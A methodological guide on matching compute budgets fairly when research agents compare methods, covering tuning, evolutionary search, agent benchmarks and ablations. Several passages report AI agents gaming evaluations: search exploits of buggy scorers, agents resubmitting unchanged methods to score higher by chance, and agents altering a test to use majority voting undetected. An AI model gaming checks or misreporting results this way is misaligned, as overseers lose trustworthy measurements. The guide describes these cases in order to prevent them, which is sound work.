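A method with more hyperparameters usually needs more trials. Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range is good and a configuration works only if every value is good. For a 95% chance of finding a working configuration, random search then needs 8 trials with one hyperparameter, 26 with two and 80 with three.

Equal numbers of trials put the method with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. That is fair if the claim is about results after a fixed amount of tuning, since users of the method would have to tune those settings too. If the claim is about the best each method can do, it is better to tune both under the same stopping rule, even if one ends up with more trials. Wen and colleagues took this approach. Counting hyperparameters can exaggerate the difference in how much tuning methods need, because many hyperparameters have little effect. Wen and colleagues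 swept eight for AdamW, but only four needed retuning as models and datasets grew, and for Muon only the learning rate did.

The search ranges can also favour one method. An agent that has spent hours on its own method may search a narrow range around values it has already found to work, while giving the baseline a wide range or one copied from the new method. For example, the optimizer Kron worked best with a weight decay of about 0.5, so a range that suited AdamW's usual 0.1 and stopped at 0.3 would have excluded Kron's best value.

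Even when all methods share the same hyperparameter ranges, the choice of ranges can affect how the methods rank. Ferreira and colleagues extracted the 14 hyperparameters automatically but set their ranges by hand. The ranges allowed models too large for the available memory, and 56% of random search's trials crashed. TPE learned to avoid such models, so narrower ranges would probably have helped random search more than TPE.

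### A procedure for tuning both arms

1. Before the first run, decide what the claim will be, whether to match trials or compute, and how much each arm gets. Put the limits in the harness, so that it refuses further trials when an arm has used its share.
2. List the hyperparameters of each arm and let each arm have its own value for those they share, such as the learning rate. Take the ranges from each method's own paper or documentation, and record them before looking at any results.
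3. Make each arm's default its first trial, and note where the default came from.
4. Have a script tune both arms with the same algorithm, such as random search or TPE. In the studies above, TPE did about as well as most methods that used a language model, and a script applies the same rule to both arms.
5. Treat crashes and early stopping in the same way for both. If the agent repairs a failed trial of the new method and runs it again, the baseline should get the same opportunity.
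6. If the best value is at the edge of its range, extend the range and give both arms the same number of extra trials.
7. Plot the expected best score against the number of trials for both arms. If either curve is still rising steeply at the end, add trials to both or limit the claim to that number of trials.
8. Retrain the best configuration of each arm with several new seeds, then score those models once on the test data.

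If there is too little compute for this, the experimenter can run fewer trials in both arms. With the uniform scores used earlier and ten trials in total, giving each method five trials results in an expected best score of 78.3 for both. Giving the new method nine trials and the baseline one would result in expected best scores of 79.0 and 75.0, a gap of 4 points between identical methods.

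## Matching inference compute and number of attempts

In evolutionary search, a common form of program search, a language model writes a candidate program and a scorer runs it. The next prompt includes some of the earlier programs and a request for an improvement. When the candidates are quick to run, most of the budget goes to inference compute for the tokens the model reads and writes.

The natural control is independent sampling, in which the same model writes many programs from the task description alone and the experimenter keeps the best one. If the control and the method being tested have the same budget, the gap between their scores shows how much feedback from earlier programs adds. Published comparisons usually give each the same number of proposed programs.

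### Why equal proposals are not equal compute

The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description. An evolutionary prompt also contains the program to be edited and some earlier programs, which grow longer as the search proceeds, so a late proposal uses more compute than an early one. Some search strategies also make extra calls to the model, for example to retry a failed edit or decide what to try next, and a count of proposals doesn't include those calls.

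Suppose a proposal costs 30,000 tokens and an independent sample costs 5,000. A search with 100 proposals then uses as many tokens as 600 samples. How much this matters depends on the task:

| Share of samples that solve the task | Chance of success with 100 samples | With 600 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 70% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

On the hard task, a control with only 100 samples would make evolution look much better than it is, but the same sixfold difference in budget changes almost nothing on the easy task.

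### Evolution and sampling at equal tokens

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured these costs in 600 logged runs with GPT-5 mini. They tested three strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each combination. For the control, the model wrote 8,000 independent programs per task.

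Depending on the task and strategy, a proposal used between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while a sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Averaged over the tasks, AdaEvolve used about 1.5 times as many tokens per proposal as OpenEvolve. On one task, the strategy that used the most tokens per proposal used 1.9 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

To compare the arms at equal token use, the researchers plotted each run's best score so far against the tokens it had used. If k runs share a budget of B tokens, each stops after B/k tokens, and the result is the best of the k scores. The researchers averaged this result over all choices of k runs from the 40, then used the value of k that gave the highest average. Choosing k this way slightly favours evolution, because a user would have to pick k before seeing the results.

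The table shows evolution's score divided by sampling's, with the range across the three strategies. The figures exclude programs that the researchers identified as invalid.

| Task | Cost of a proposal, in samples | Score ratio at equal proposals | Score ratio at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points inside a triangle) | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
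| Cloudcast (planning cheap data transfers) | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Circle packing in a square | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

At equal tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, all on Heilbronn, it was 23–28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify evolutionary search is often an accounting artefact, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 advantages were already 5% or less at equal proposals.

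The large budget gap had little effect partly because returns from sampling had nearly flattened (last column of the table), so several times as many samples could add little on most tasks. The mean price ratio of 5.7 corresponds to about two and a half doublings.

The same flattening makes the comparison favour sampling. The 8,000 samples limited the token budget, so evolution could use only about a fifth of its logged tokens. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, so the researchers treat their margins as lower bounds.

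Whether a 5% advantage is small also depends on the size of the differences that matter on the task. In circle packing, where the goal is to maximise the sum of the circles' radii, the scores of competing published systems differ by less than 0.01%, so a 4% advantage is very large by comparison.

The results also varied between models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage at equal tokens was 1–7% on circle packing and 17–26% on Heilbronn, similar to the GPT-5 mini results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three other tasks, evolution kept almost all of its advantage when tokens were equalised, with an average ratio of 1.31 at equal proposals and 1.30 at equal tokens. On Cloudcast, where evolution had barely beaten sampling with GPT-5 mini, the ratio was at least 1.53 at equal tokens.

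Counting model calls instead of proposals did little to fix the comparison, because later calls also have longer prompts. The average ratio fell from 1.085 to 1.083, compared with 1.069 when counting tokens. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost, because providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. Reasoning, which the model writes, made up 24–47% of a sample's tokens but only 8–14% of a proposal's on average, so the gap between a proposal and a sample was probably smaller in dollars than in tokens.

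### Invalid programs

A bug in the scorer had a much larger effect than the choice of unit. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program initially scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample, but that program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that every transaction appeared. After the researchers removed such programs, the ratio at equal tokens fell from 5.06 to 1.02. Putting the invalid programs back would raise the average ratio over all 15 combinations from 1.07 to about 1.35.

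Equal budgets would not have exposed this error. The ratio was 5.06 at both equal proposals and equal tokens, because the search found the exploit early and with few tokens.

Selection makes exploits more common as a search continues. Once an invalid program gets a high score, the search gives it to the model to build on. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Independent sampling can also produce an invalid program, but later samples don't build on it.

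Rerunning programs and checking their coverage did not catch every invalid program. Some Cloudcast programs delivered all the data but calculated the transfer cost from prices they supplied themselves. The researchers found them by comparing the programs' network data with the original. Removing one such program reduced EvoX's ratio on that task from 1.08 to 1.05. PRISM had invalid winners in 22 of 120 runs, including programs that answered only 2% of requests. The logs already recorded the success rate, so a simple filter removed these winners.

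Removing invalid programs after a search does not show what the search would have found with a correct scorer, because it used part of its budget to refine the exploit. If the exploit dominated a run, the scorer needs to be corrected and the run repeated.

### Rankings that change with the number of runs

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, the same four researchers (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a budget between separate runs and proposals within each run. They used the same three strategies and five tasks, again with 40 runs of 200 proposals. The table shows the expected best score on two of the tasks, where higher is better. Cloudcast scores are in thousandths and Heilbronn scores in hundredths.

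| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Heilbronn, 1 run | Heilbronn, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

EvoX was worst on Cloudcast with one run and best with 40. Repetition helps a strategy more when its runs vary widely, just as tuning helps a method more when its trial scores vary widely. However, the reversal may depend on an invalid program, because EvoX's top Cloudcast score in the later token study came from a program that misreported its transfer cost. After the correction, AdaEvolve's ratio with equal numbers of proposals was 1.06 and EvoX's was 1.05.

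On transaction scheduling, OpenEvolve overtook EvoX at 40 runs with a program that left out about 45 of the 300 transactions, so that change in ranking is not evidence of better scheduling. The Heilbronn reversal is more trustworthy because its scorer checks the output itself, although EvoX led by only 0.7%.

The best way to divide a budget also differed between strategies. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Long runs include more late proposals, which use more tokens. *Evolution or Illusion?* counted only proposals, so its recommended divisions might change if the budget were measured in tokens.

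*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of attempts when comparing alternative search procedures with a baseline that always edited the best program found so far. Each alternative had five runs. The baseline had 100 runs on each problem with two smaller models and 30 with two larger ones. The researchers compared the best of an alternative's five runs with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random, and repeated the draw 100,000 times to estimate how often the baseline would do at least as well with equal attempts.

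One study tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model-written candidates. No procedure was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler procedures. The study gave each procedure the same number of candidates but did not match token use. Full OpenEvolve adds other programs to the prompt, so it probably used more tokens per candidate than the simpler procedures. Unequal token budgets are therefore unlikely to explain its poor results.

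### Simple baselines, prompts and problem definitions

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems. Each method could spend $20 per problem on calls to Gemini 2.5 models. One baseline was independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generated a batch of programs, then put a random selection of those that ran successfully, regardless of score, into the prompts for the next batch.

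| Baseline | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Gideoni and colleagues accurately report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and that the sequential baseline did so on six, but independent sampling lost more often than it won. The sequential baseline's results are therefore stronger evidence that ShinkaEvolve's more complicated selection rules added little. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a second run might have changed some of the results. The models also differed, since both baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro while ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper models.

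The prompt can give one arm an advantage that token counts don't measure. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, advice on where to place large and small circles, and the names of suitable optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt containing minimal hints. Six runs are too few to measure the effect (if the prompts made no difference, a gap this large in the expected direction would still occur 20% of the time), but the hints clearly contain someone else's work. The baseline should get the same hints, or they should be removed from both arms.

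The definition of the problem can matter even more. The earlier system AlphaEvolve had improved the best bound on the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), and all three arms in the new study matched that. When the researchers rewrote the problem to let programs search a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. If only one arm had received the new definition, its advantage would have looked like the result of a better search.

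The same study tested scaffolds, which are programs that combine several language-model calls to answer a question. A simple scaffold asks the model the same question several times and takes a majority vote. Automated searches chose scaffolds using 2024 questions from a mathematics competition, and the researchers tested them on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for the chosen scaffolds and by about 5 for majority voting, which scored higher on the 2025 questions. The 2024 scores were noisy, so the searches had partly selected scaffolds that got lucky. The natural control for such scaffolds is a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens per question.

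### Comparisons between research agents

Research agents often compete on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The usual measure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal. The official leaderboard lists each agent's language models and running time but has no column for hardware or cost.

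*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an agent of the same name, collects some of the missing details. MARS+ is a version of the agent with more hardware and two searches running at once.

| Agent | Language model | Hardware | Time limit | Prior knowledge | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 A100 GPU, 36 cores | 12 hours | None | 29.3% |
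| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 1 V100 GPU, 12 cores | 12 hours | None | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 A800 GPU, 64 cores | 24 hours | Expert knowledge base | 43.6% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 H100 GPU, 24 cores | 24 hours or $200 | Knowledge from several sources | 50.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 2 RTX 4090 GPUs, 36 cores | 24 hours | Warm-up on 407 Kaggle competitions | 56.4% |
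| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 A100 GPU, 12 cores | 24 hours | None | 56.0% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 2 H100 GPUs, 48 cores | 24 hours | None | 62.7% |

These medal rates support claims about whole systems, but they can't show which agent has the better search strategy, because the language model, hardware, time and prior knowledge all differ. Leeroo also had an unusual rule of stopping as soon as the benchmark's own grading software awarded a medal. That software uses the hidden test answers, so the rule could preserve a medal that further work might have lost.

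*MARS* isolates the effect of strategy by running three agents with the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, on identical machines for 24 hours. The MARS agent won medals in 56.0% of competitions, compared with 37.8% for AIRA-dojo and 32.4% for AIDE. MARS+ scored 6.7 points higher than MARS, but that gain combines the effects of better hardware and a second search. Changing the model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro produced a larger gain, raising MARS's score from 43.1% to 56.0%.

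MARS and AIRA-dojo had equal machines and time limits but spent different amounts on the language model. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs, MARS cost $60.50 and had a medal rate of 43.1%, while AIRA-dojo cost $39.00 and had a rate of 24.4%. When the researchers gave MARS only four hours, it cost $9.60 and still reached 28.4%, though its lead shrank from 18.7 points to 4.0. Cutting the new method's budget below the baseline's is a useful alternative when rerunning the baseline is expensive, because if the new method still wins, extra budget can't explain the win. However, the cheaper run doesn't measure the advantage at equal cost.

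The number of attempts also affects medal rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that, in tests from the benchmark's launch, eight attempts per competition raised the medal rate of OpenAI's o1-preview from 16.9% to 34.1%. If every attempt at every competition had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, eight attempts would have reached 77%. The gain was much smaller because some competitions were easy for the agent and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts often won medals in competitions where it already had one. In the same tests, extending GPT-4o's time from 24 to 100 hours raised its rate from 8.7% to 11.8%, while more GPU power made little difference. These models are old, so the effects may differ in size for current agents.

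Simple baselines can also compete when methods get equal machine time. Gideoni and colleagues gave three methods 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten Kaggle competitions. Sequential conditioned sampling beat AIDE in six competitions, and the two methods each won five medals. Independent sampling beat AIDE in two and won three medals, so feedback from earlier programs seems to have helped on these tasks.

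*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) matched agents even more closely. The benchmark has 18 machine learning research tasks. Its six agents used the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and software for running experiments. They saw only validation scores, and the benchmark tested the program with the best validation score once at the end. Each agent had three runs per task and 100 steps per run. A step was one execution of the validation command, and calls to the language model did not count.

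The AI Scientist's tree search had the highest average improvement, at 0.193 on a normalised scale, but the much simpler keep-or-discard strategy of Karpathy's autoresearch reached 0.192. The agents again had equal numbers of steps, but their token use ranged from 0.93 million per run for OpenEvolve to 2.29 million for the first version of The AI Scientist. OpenEvolve ranked fourth and the first version of The AI Scientist ranked fifth.

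Zou and colleagues found no correlation between token use and improvement across the 324 runs (−0.005). This doesn't show that extra tokens are useless, because the calculation pooled tasks whose typical improvements ranged from about 0.01 to 0.9, and differences between tasks could hide an effect within each task. A direct test would be to run one agent on the same task with several token budgets.

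To run the agents on shared infrastructure, the researchers removed each agent's own editor and some other components, so the results may understate what the complete systems can do. They then built a seventh agent, which switched to a broader search when progress stalled, and it scored 0.208. They based its design on the results from these same 18 tasks, so a fair test would need new tasks.

### Automated and human alignment ideas

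*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) raises the same problem in a comparison between agents and people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small language models. They compared the agents' best methods with 30 ideas that 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted for seven of the faults.

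The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The two arms had very different resources for each fault:

| Resource | Human researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | About 4 on average | About 150 |
| Working time | Up to 8 hours per idea | Five agents for up to 48 hours |
| Scores seen while working | None | After every method |
| Training compute, at 30 minutes per run | About 6 GPU-hours | About 75 GPU-hours |
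| Pay or model fees | Up to $1,200 per idea | Up to about $960 |

The GPU-hour and dollar totals follow from the study's limits of three training runs for each human idea and one for each agent method, and from its rates of $150 an hour for researchers and $4 an hour for each agent.

The difference in attempts could produce the result by itself. If human and agent ideas were equally good and their scores were independent draws, the agents' best of 150 would beat the humans' best of 4 about 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven faults about 80% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide because real agent methods build on each other, but it shows that winning on all seven is weak evidence that the agents' individual ideas were better.

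Feedback was probably just as important. The study scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements on several benchmarks, so failing to improve on even one gave a score of zero. An agent could see which benchmark its method had failed on and correct the method, but a human researcher could not. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

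On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, less than one researcher's time limit. But five agents worked in parallel, and they saw scores throughout. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison is indirect and that the maximum of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. They present the result as evidence that agents can produce promising methods at a scale people can't match. The evidence fits that claim, which is about the agents and their scale together, and the agents' low cost supports it.

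Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its fault, though none became a reported result. A harness can prevent this kind of cheating by recognising identical submissions and averaging their scores.

A fairer test of the ideas could use the first method each agent proposed before seeing any scores. That would give five agent ideas per fault, close to the human average of four, and each idea could have three training runs. A test of research ability over time would need to let the human researchers see scores and revise their methods as well.

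The study's other comparison was much better matched. The agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, with the same faults, models and rules. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that a human starting idea adds little once an agent can test many methods, but it doesn't show whether a single human idea is better or worse than a single agent idea.

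### A procedure for comparing searches

1. Choose the unit before the search starts. Tokens suit a comparison of search strategies that use the same model. Dollars at stated prices suit a comparison that involves different models, and machine time suits one in which training is the main cost. Keep the model, hints, problem definition and starting program the same, and set the number of runs for each arm.
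2. Price every call to the language model. Include retries, planning, summaries and calls that produced no working program. Separate the tokens read, read from cache and written, as in the budget record described earlier. Save the running total with every score, so that later readers can recalculate the comparison in another unit.
3. Plot the best score so far against the budget used, for the search and for independent sampling. Average over several runs in each arm and show the range. If the sampling curve stops early, buy more samples, which are usually cheap. If one curve is still rising at the end, limit the claim to the budgets tested.
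4. Check validity in both arms with the same code. Rerun the winning programs, confirm that each one completed the whole task, and compare any prices or data they used with the originals. If a winner fails, check the next-best program until one passes. Recording a coverage figure for every candidate during the search, such as the number of transactions scheduled, makes this check almost free.

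## Ablations that separate the method from its budget

A comparison at equal budgets shows whether a new method scored better at that budget. A mechanism claim also needs evidence that the components it names produced the gain, and it should state the budgets at which the gain appears. Before making such a claim, an agent should run at least these controls:

- Budget-only control: The baseline runs again with the new method's whole budget.
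- New method at the baseline's budget: The new method runs again with only what the baseline had.
- Single-change ablations: For each component named in the claim, the agent reruns the full method with only that component removed or replaced.
- Repeated seeds: The agent runs every version with several random seeds.

### Two methods at two budgets

Running both methods at both budgets gives a table with four cells. In this invented example, an agent has trained baseline B for 10,000 steps and a new method, E, for 14,000. It then trains B for 14,000 steps and E for 10,000, with the learning-rate schedule set to match the length of each run.

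| Loss (lower is better) | 10,000 steps | 14,000 steps | Improvement from extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline B | 3.20 | 3.13 | 0.07 |
| New method E | 3.22 | 3.08 | 0.14 |
| E's advantage over B | −0.02 | 0.05 | |

The original comparison, E at 14,000 steps against B at 10,000, shows a gain of 0.12. The split described earlier attributes 0.05 of this to the method and 0.07 to the extra steps. The agent could instead compare the methods at 10,000 steps, where E is 0.02 worse than B, and then add the 0.14 that E gains from the extra steps. Both splits add up to 0.12, but they differ because E gains twice as much as B from the extra steps. The difference between those two gains, 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.07, is the interaction between method and budget, and it can't be attributed to either alone.

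If the agent had run only the matched comparison at 10,000 steps, it would have dropped E, and if it had run only the one at 14,000, it would have reported that E is better in general. The four cells support the narrower claim that E helps in 14,000-step runs and slightly hurts in 10,000-step runs. E overtakes B somewhere between the two lengths, but these runs don't show where, or whether its lead keeps growing after 14,000 steps.

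The columns can also represent two amounts of data, tuning or inference compute. If E had both more steps and more tuning trials, the columns would be B's whole budget and E's whole budget. The table would then show the joint effect of the extra resources, and separating their individual effects would require more columns.

### Seed noise and the number of seeds

Suppose that changing the seed shifts each loss with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042. E's advantage of 0.05 at 14,000 steps is only 1.2 standard errors and its disadvantage of 0.02 at 10,000 steps is 0.5, so neither is distinguishable from chance. The only clear difference between E and B would be the unmatched gap of 0.12, at 2.8 standard errors, but that gap could come from the method, the extra steps, or both.

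More seeds reduce the noise. With n seeds per cell, the difference between two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

The interaction involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the number to 32(σ/δ)².

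| Effect | Size | Seeds per cell, if σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| E against B at 10,000 steps | 0.02 | 36 |
| E against B at 14,000 steps | 0.05 | 6 |
| Extra steps for B | 0.07 | 3 |
| Interaction | 0.07 | 6 |

The formula treats σ as known, so estimating it from the same few runs requires one or two more seeds per cell. The experimenter can estimate σ in advance by rerunning the baseline, but with five runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice is a better choice than the difference already observed, which may be partly luck. The experimenter should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the lead becomes significant makes a false positive more likely.

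Using the same seeds in both arms can save runs. If seeds that give B a low loss also tend to give E a low loss, part of the noise cancels, and the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two arms' losses. Changing the architecture can bring this correlation close to zero, so the experimenter should check it before relying on it.

Experiments on research agents rarely use enough seeds to detect small effects. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) introduces Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, which runs several agents in parallel and lets them share what they learn. To test the value of sharing, the team ran the system three times with it and three times without. With sharing, the system progressed faster and had a slightly higher final score, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant. By the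 formula above, three runs per version can reliably detect only differences of at least 2.3 standard deviations, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of sharing on the final score.

### Where ablations go wrong

Removing a component often changes the budget too. A model with one fewer layer has fewer parameters and trains faster, so it completes more steps under a time limit. The experimenter can avoid this by replacing the component with a plain part, such as an ordinary layer, that has the same size and uses the same compute. If no such part exists, the experimenter can run the ablated version twice, once with the same number of steps as the full model and once with the same training time, which doubles the compute for that ablation.

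Extra computation can be a large part of a new design. In one run of The Agentic Scientist, an agent redesigned a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler features. The new version reduced reconstruction error by 29–54% but took about 40 times as long to fit. An ablation that removes the new processing steps would also remove most of the extra computation. A budget-only control would instead give the old design about 40 times its usual compute, for example by fitting a larger version on more data.

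A component that can be set to do nothing is easier to test. In another run, an agent designed an evolution strategy, an algorithm that samples many candidate solutions and moves towards the better ones. In its design, small neural networks adjusted a classical algorithm by multiplying some of its quantities by factors between ½ and 2. Fixing every factor at 1 restored the classical update rules without changing the rest of the program, and the agent ran both versions on the same eight seeds. However, training the networks had taken extra compute. A stricter control would use the same amount of compute to tune the classical algorithm.

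An ablated version usually keeps hyperparameters chosen for the full method. The prompt for The Agentic Scientist's ablation agent tells it to "change ONLY the declared component" and not to optimise the result any further. This isolates the code change, but it can exaggerate what the component contributes. Suppose that removing a component raises the loss from 3.08 to 3.12 at the old learning rate, but only to 3.09 at a learning rate that suits the simpler version. The component then contributes 0.01 instead of 0.04. The remedy is to run a small learning-rate sweep of equal size for both versions. With three learning rates, each ablation takes about three times as much compute. The experimenter can reduce this by sweeping with one seed and repeating only the best setting with new seeds.

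Components can also interact. Suppose either of two components alone lowers the loss from 3.13 to 3.08, and using both gives no further gain. Removing one at a time leaves the loss at 3.08, so neither seems to matter, although removing both would raise it to 3.13. Testing every combination of k components takes 2^k versions, or 32 for five components. A smaller design takes 2k + 2 versions, or 12 for five components: the baseline, the full method, the full method without each component, and the baseline with each component added. It would expose the problem in this example, but it can miss interactions among three or more components.

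Adding components one after another is cheaper still, but the result depends on the order. Lange and colleagues describe a run on a system that reads a long document in chunks and turns each chunk into a small update to a language model's weights. The model then has to recall one fact from the document. The agent reported these accuracies, all with a limit of three hours of training on one GPU:

| Version | Accuracy |
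|---|---|
| Merge all updates without looking at the question | 0.52 |
| Choose the relevant update from the question | 0.91 |
| Also focus on the relevant passage within the chunk | 0.93 |
| Also avoid cutting facts in half between chunks | 0.98 |

Choosing the update from the question adds some computation when the model answers but no parameters or training, so extra training can't explain the jump to 0.91. The later gains of 0.02 and 0.05 are less certain because each configuration ran only once, and some otherwise valid runs fell to zero accuracy. Because of the order of the changes, the results also don't show what the last two would do without the first.

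A component's importance can also depend on the task. Researchers used a development version of The Agentic Scientist to study a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for calculating updates. The most important component on MNIST (handwritten digits) was a wider activation function. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), it was a correction that centred the error signal. Repeating the ablations on a second dataset roughly doubles the compute they need, but if they are run on only one, any claim about a component's importance should name that dataset.

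The last common problem is choosing ablations after seeing the results. Suppose an agent runs nine equally good versions once each, with seed noise of 0.03, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. That loss will be about 0.045 too low on average. If the agent then removes a component that does nothing and runs the program again, the loss will typically rise by 0.045, and the component will seem useful. Rerunning the full method with new seeds alongside the ablations fixes this, and adds one more version to run.

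An agent can also skip an ablation that would probably weaken its claim. In an open-ended search, nobody can list the components to ablate in advance, because the agent hasn't invented them yet. But the agent can commit to a list after the search ends and before the first ablation runs, along with the metric and the smallest effect that counts. This takes no compute, and a validation contract (a set of checks agreed in advance) can require it.

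### What research agents can do

The Agentic Scientist runs ablations as a separate stage. After the search selects a program, an agent compares its code with the initial program and proposes baselines and ablations, each with a hypothesis and a plan. A second agent rejects any proposal that is irrelevant or infeasible, or that changes more than one thing. Coding agents then carry out the remaining plans in separate workspaces and score the results alongside the unchanged initial and selected programs. Scoring uses several seeds if the user requests them.

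Lange and colleagues ran the system 70 times, on five tasks with 14 combinations of language model and coding tool. Some ablations counted against the agents' ideas. For example, a new training loss for tabular data had no measurable benefit, and a model that predicted frames of the video game Pong did better in development tests without one of its new components. However, the researchers judged the papers with an automated reviewer, which doesn't show how often the ablations led to the right conclusion.

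The system also doesn't require a budget-only control. In these runs, the agents spent 20 rounds improving their program while the initial program stayed unchanged, so single-change ablations can't show how much of the gain 20 rounds of ordinary tuning would have achieved. In a separate experiment, agents had to improve how a language model learns to solve mathematics problems. In two of the three runs with Kimi K3, the agent changed the test so that the language model answered several times and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy through extra inference compute rather than better training. Neither the evaluation program nor the agents' checklist flagged the change, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the programs. Giving the baseline the same majority vote would have measured the vote's effect.

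Planning the right ablations is hard for language models. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested this step without having models run any experiments. In the author task, a model read a paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations. Language-model judges compared these with the 230 ablations reported in 83 papers. In the reviewer task, a model read a full conference submission and proposed two missing ablations, which the judges compared with those that reviewers had requested for 350 submissions.

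GPT-5.4 did best of the models, finding 45% of the reference ablations on average over the two tasks, and 33% of its proposals matched one. In the author task, ten PhD students each planned ablations for one paper. They reached an F1 score (a combined measure of both percentages) of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. An agent that could work in several steps did no better than a single prompt. Newer models may score higher.

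Useful proposals that the original authors never ran explain little of the shortfall. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 proposals from GPT-5.4 and found that 58 matched a reference ablation and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. The automatic scores are also somewhat noisy, since the judges agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

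Models were better at proposing to remove a component than to modify one. When they proposed modifications, they often suggested different hyperparameter values instead of a meaningful substitute. Replacing a component with one that uses the same budget is a modification, so agents may be least likely to propose the ablations that keep budgets equal. The author task also counts only changes to the method's components, so a model would get no credit for proposing a control that changes only the budget.

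Running ablations seems easier than choosing them, at least in a narrow field. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works on programs for predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when a gene is altered. The agent first reproduces the published model, to within 5% on its main scores. It then edits separate copies of the code, retrains each one and measures the change. Six researchers attempted the same tasks with a two-hour limit and no outside documentation. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three published programs.

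| | Reproduction | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AblateCell | 96.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| Human researchers | 72.3% | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| RepoMaster (a general coding agent) | 69.4% | 41.6% | 33.3% |

AblateCell also identified 93.3% of the components that experts ranked among the five most important in each program. These figures measure whether the agent finished its runs and found influential parts of existing models, not whether it could separate the effect of a new method from that of a larger budget.

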